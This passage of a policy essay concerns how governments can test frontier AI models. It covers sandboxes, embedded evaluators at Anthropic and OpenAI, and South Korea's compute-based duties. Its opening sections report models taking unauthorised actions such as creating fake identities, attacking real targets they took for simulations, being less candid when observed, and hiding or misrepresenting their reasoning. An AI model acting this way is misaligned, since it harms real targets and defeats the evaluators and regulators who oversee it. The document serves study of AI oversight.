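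The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test meant to be realistic, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

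A sealed copy of part of the internet is a reasonable compromise, but it has to be convincing because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

People usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has demonstrated that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model can also mistake a real situation for a test and behave worse.

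Anthropic read what the models wrote about their surroundings in the simulated hacking exercise. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24 per cent, it treated the systems as real but the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did reach that conclusion, they were less likely to do severe harm.

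Anthropic acknowledges that the measurements are flawed because the models correctly recognized that they were in an exercise. Some clues may have been easy to spot, such as messages supposedly from humans that read as if an AI had written them. Harm in an exercise that a model has recognized does not necessarily predict harm in the real world.

A model's statements are also unreliable evidence of what it has figured out. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said that the models' own statements had not justified such a strong claim.

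It had changed its view after further experiments on Mythos 5. When researchers re-ran the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the evidence in the incident had been clear enough for the model to interpret correctly.

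In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Regulators are outside observers, so the model may be less open with them about possible harm.

A clean test record can be weak evidence of safety if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 150 test runs without causing harm. If all 150 resemble real use, the regulator can rule out a rate of harm above about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model recognised 135 of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 15 are informative, and the regulator can rule out only rates above about 18 per cent. The regulator would also have to know which 15 runs were informative. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of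 it, which would make those runs even harder to identify.

One remedy is to study a model's real work as well as its test results. Trials with real customers provide some of this evidence for applications, but the evidence for a model used internally is in the developer's own records.

### The case for a frontier sandbox

Sandboxes still have advantages that governments could build on. Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox gave staff at three agencies an early look at how Google's agent fails. Officials learn more from watching a failure than from reading a company's summary of it, and this helps them ask better questions about the next product.

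IMDA, one of those agencies, has since issued a guide to testing AI agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests. IMDA would probably have written a guide anyway, but practical experience should have helped it write one that testers can use.

In South Korea, the science minister can already attach conditions to a sandbox trial, demand reports, require insurance and end the trial early. A government could extend such powers to frontier developers by basing entry to the sandbox on the computing power used in training, or on a model's first use inside the company, instead of on a sale. In return, developers could receive legal protection for agreed tests and a confidential way to report failures.

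A frontier sandbox could turn requests that others have already made into conditions of entry. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, well before release. Ng (2026) reports in *Singapore International Cyber Week* that several countries used a closed-door meeting in October to ask Anthropic and OpenAI to report more quickly when AI systems carry out attacks. K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026).

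The main objection is that legal relief helps firms that need permission, but a frontier developer can usually train a model and use it internally without asking for any. The developer would therefore have little reason to join a voluntary scheme. A compulsory scheme would be ordinary regulation, and officials could no longer count on the willing cooperation that makes sandboxes informative.

The three countries would also struggle to enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and Singapore cannot inspect an office in San Francisco. Singapore could refuse market access to a company that stayed out, but Singaporean hospitals and banks would then lose that company's products.

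Another objection is that a public agency hosting a frontier model would have to protect it from theft and keep it from reaching outside systems. A specialist testing firm failed at the second task, and most regulators have less experience. Testing on the developer's premises would avoid moving the model, but the regulator would then depend on the developer's equipment and staff.

Even a well-run testing scheme could, like an ordinary sandbox, make a model look safer than it is, because the tests would cover only a few of the model's abilities.

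### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Independent evaluators who work inside a developer's offices can come closer to meeting the four conditions than the existing sandboxes do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR examines this information and publishes its conclusions.

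EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR evaluators have Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for all four:

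| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success at tasks |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

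These evaluators can study models before release, and the developer does not have to send the models anywhere. They can also deal with test awareness better than a sandbox can. For example, Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's everyday internal use, where the model is doing real work.

The weakness of independent assessments is that the company being assessed sets many of the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check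 the reasoning.

OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

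Apollo's terms give it some protection against interference. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Evaluators can warn the public, but unlike a regulator, they cannot order a company to stop training or using a model. A Japanese or South Korean regulator could still use their reports, for example by asking a company for an embedded evaluator's conclusions before approving a medical product built on its model. The regulator would then have evidence about the underlying model as well as results from the product's trial, without every country having to build its own frontier laboratory.

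### South Korea's duties for high-compute models

South Korea's AI Basic Act may require developers of large-scale advanced AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to set up a system for managing them. According to the International Trade Administration, the criteria include using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, using state-of-the-art technology and having a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days.

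This approach fills two gaps in the sandboxes. The duties cover the model itself, and a developer cannot avoid them by not applying to a sandbox. A training-compute threshold can also identify a model before anyone builds a product on it.

The law is less certain to help with an American model that is used only inside the company that developed it. South Korea's influence over foreign companies comes mainly from their business there. A company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if, for example, it earned at least 10 billion won (6.6 million US dollars) from AI services in the previous year or averages a million Korean users a day. Neither figure measures what the company runs internally.

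Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better tools and more time to work can make a model more capable without further training. The value of a required risk assessment depends on its quality. Anthropic tested its models extensively and still failed to anticipate the hacking incidents. South Korea's science ministry could learn more by having independent testers repeat some of a developer's work, but it is deferring most investigations until at least January 2027.

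### Joint tests and tabletop exercises

Governments can also build expertise by testing models together. Singapore's AI safety institute describes an exercise in which several national institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The institutes combined their technical and language skills to develop a common approach to multilingual testing. Companies do not have to apply for such tests, although the institutes need access to the model.

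In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined emergency and decide what they would do, without needing a model. In October 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and Google brought together cybersecurity policymakers, critical infrastructure leaders and AI safety experts for one on AI agents. According to CSA's *Press Releases*, participants examined the risks of autonomous agents, discussed safeguards and looked for ways to cooperate internationally.

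A discussion exercise costs little, puts no outside system at risk, and can expose practical gaps, such as uncertainty over who has the authority to disconnect an agent. But it cannot reveal an ability that no participant has imagined. Google helped run this exercise, as it did the earlier sandbox, so an independent expert should check whether the scenario left out awkward questions about developers.

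In November, Singapore's annual exercise for critical infrastructure set human defenders against hundreds of AI agents on a simulated network. *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026) reports that the agents could take control of the network within hours. The exercise tested the defenders, but a similar network could also be used to test a frontier model in a contained environment, if a developer supplied the model and the network's connections were checked first.
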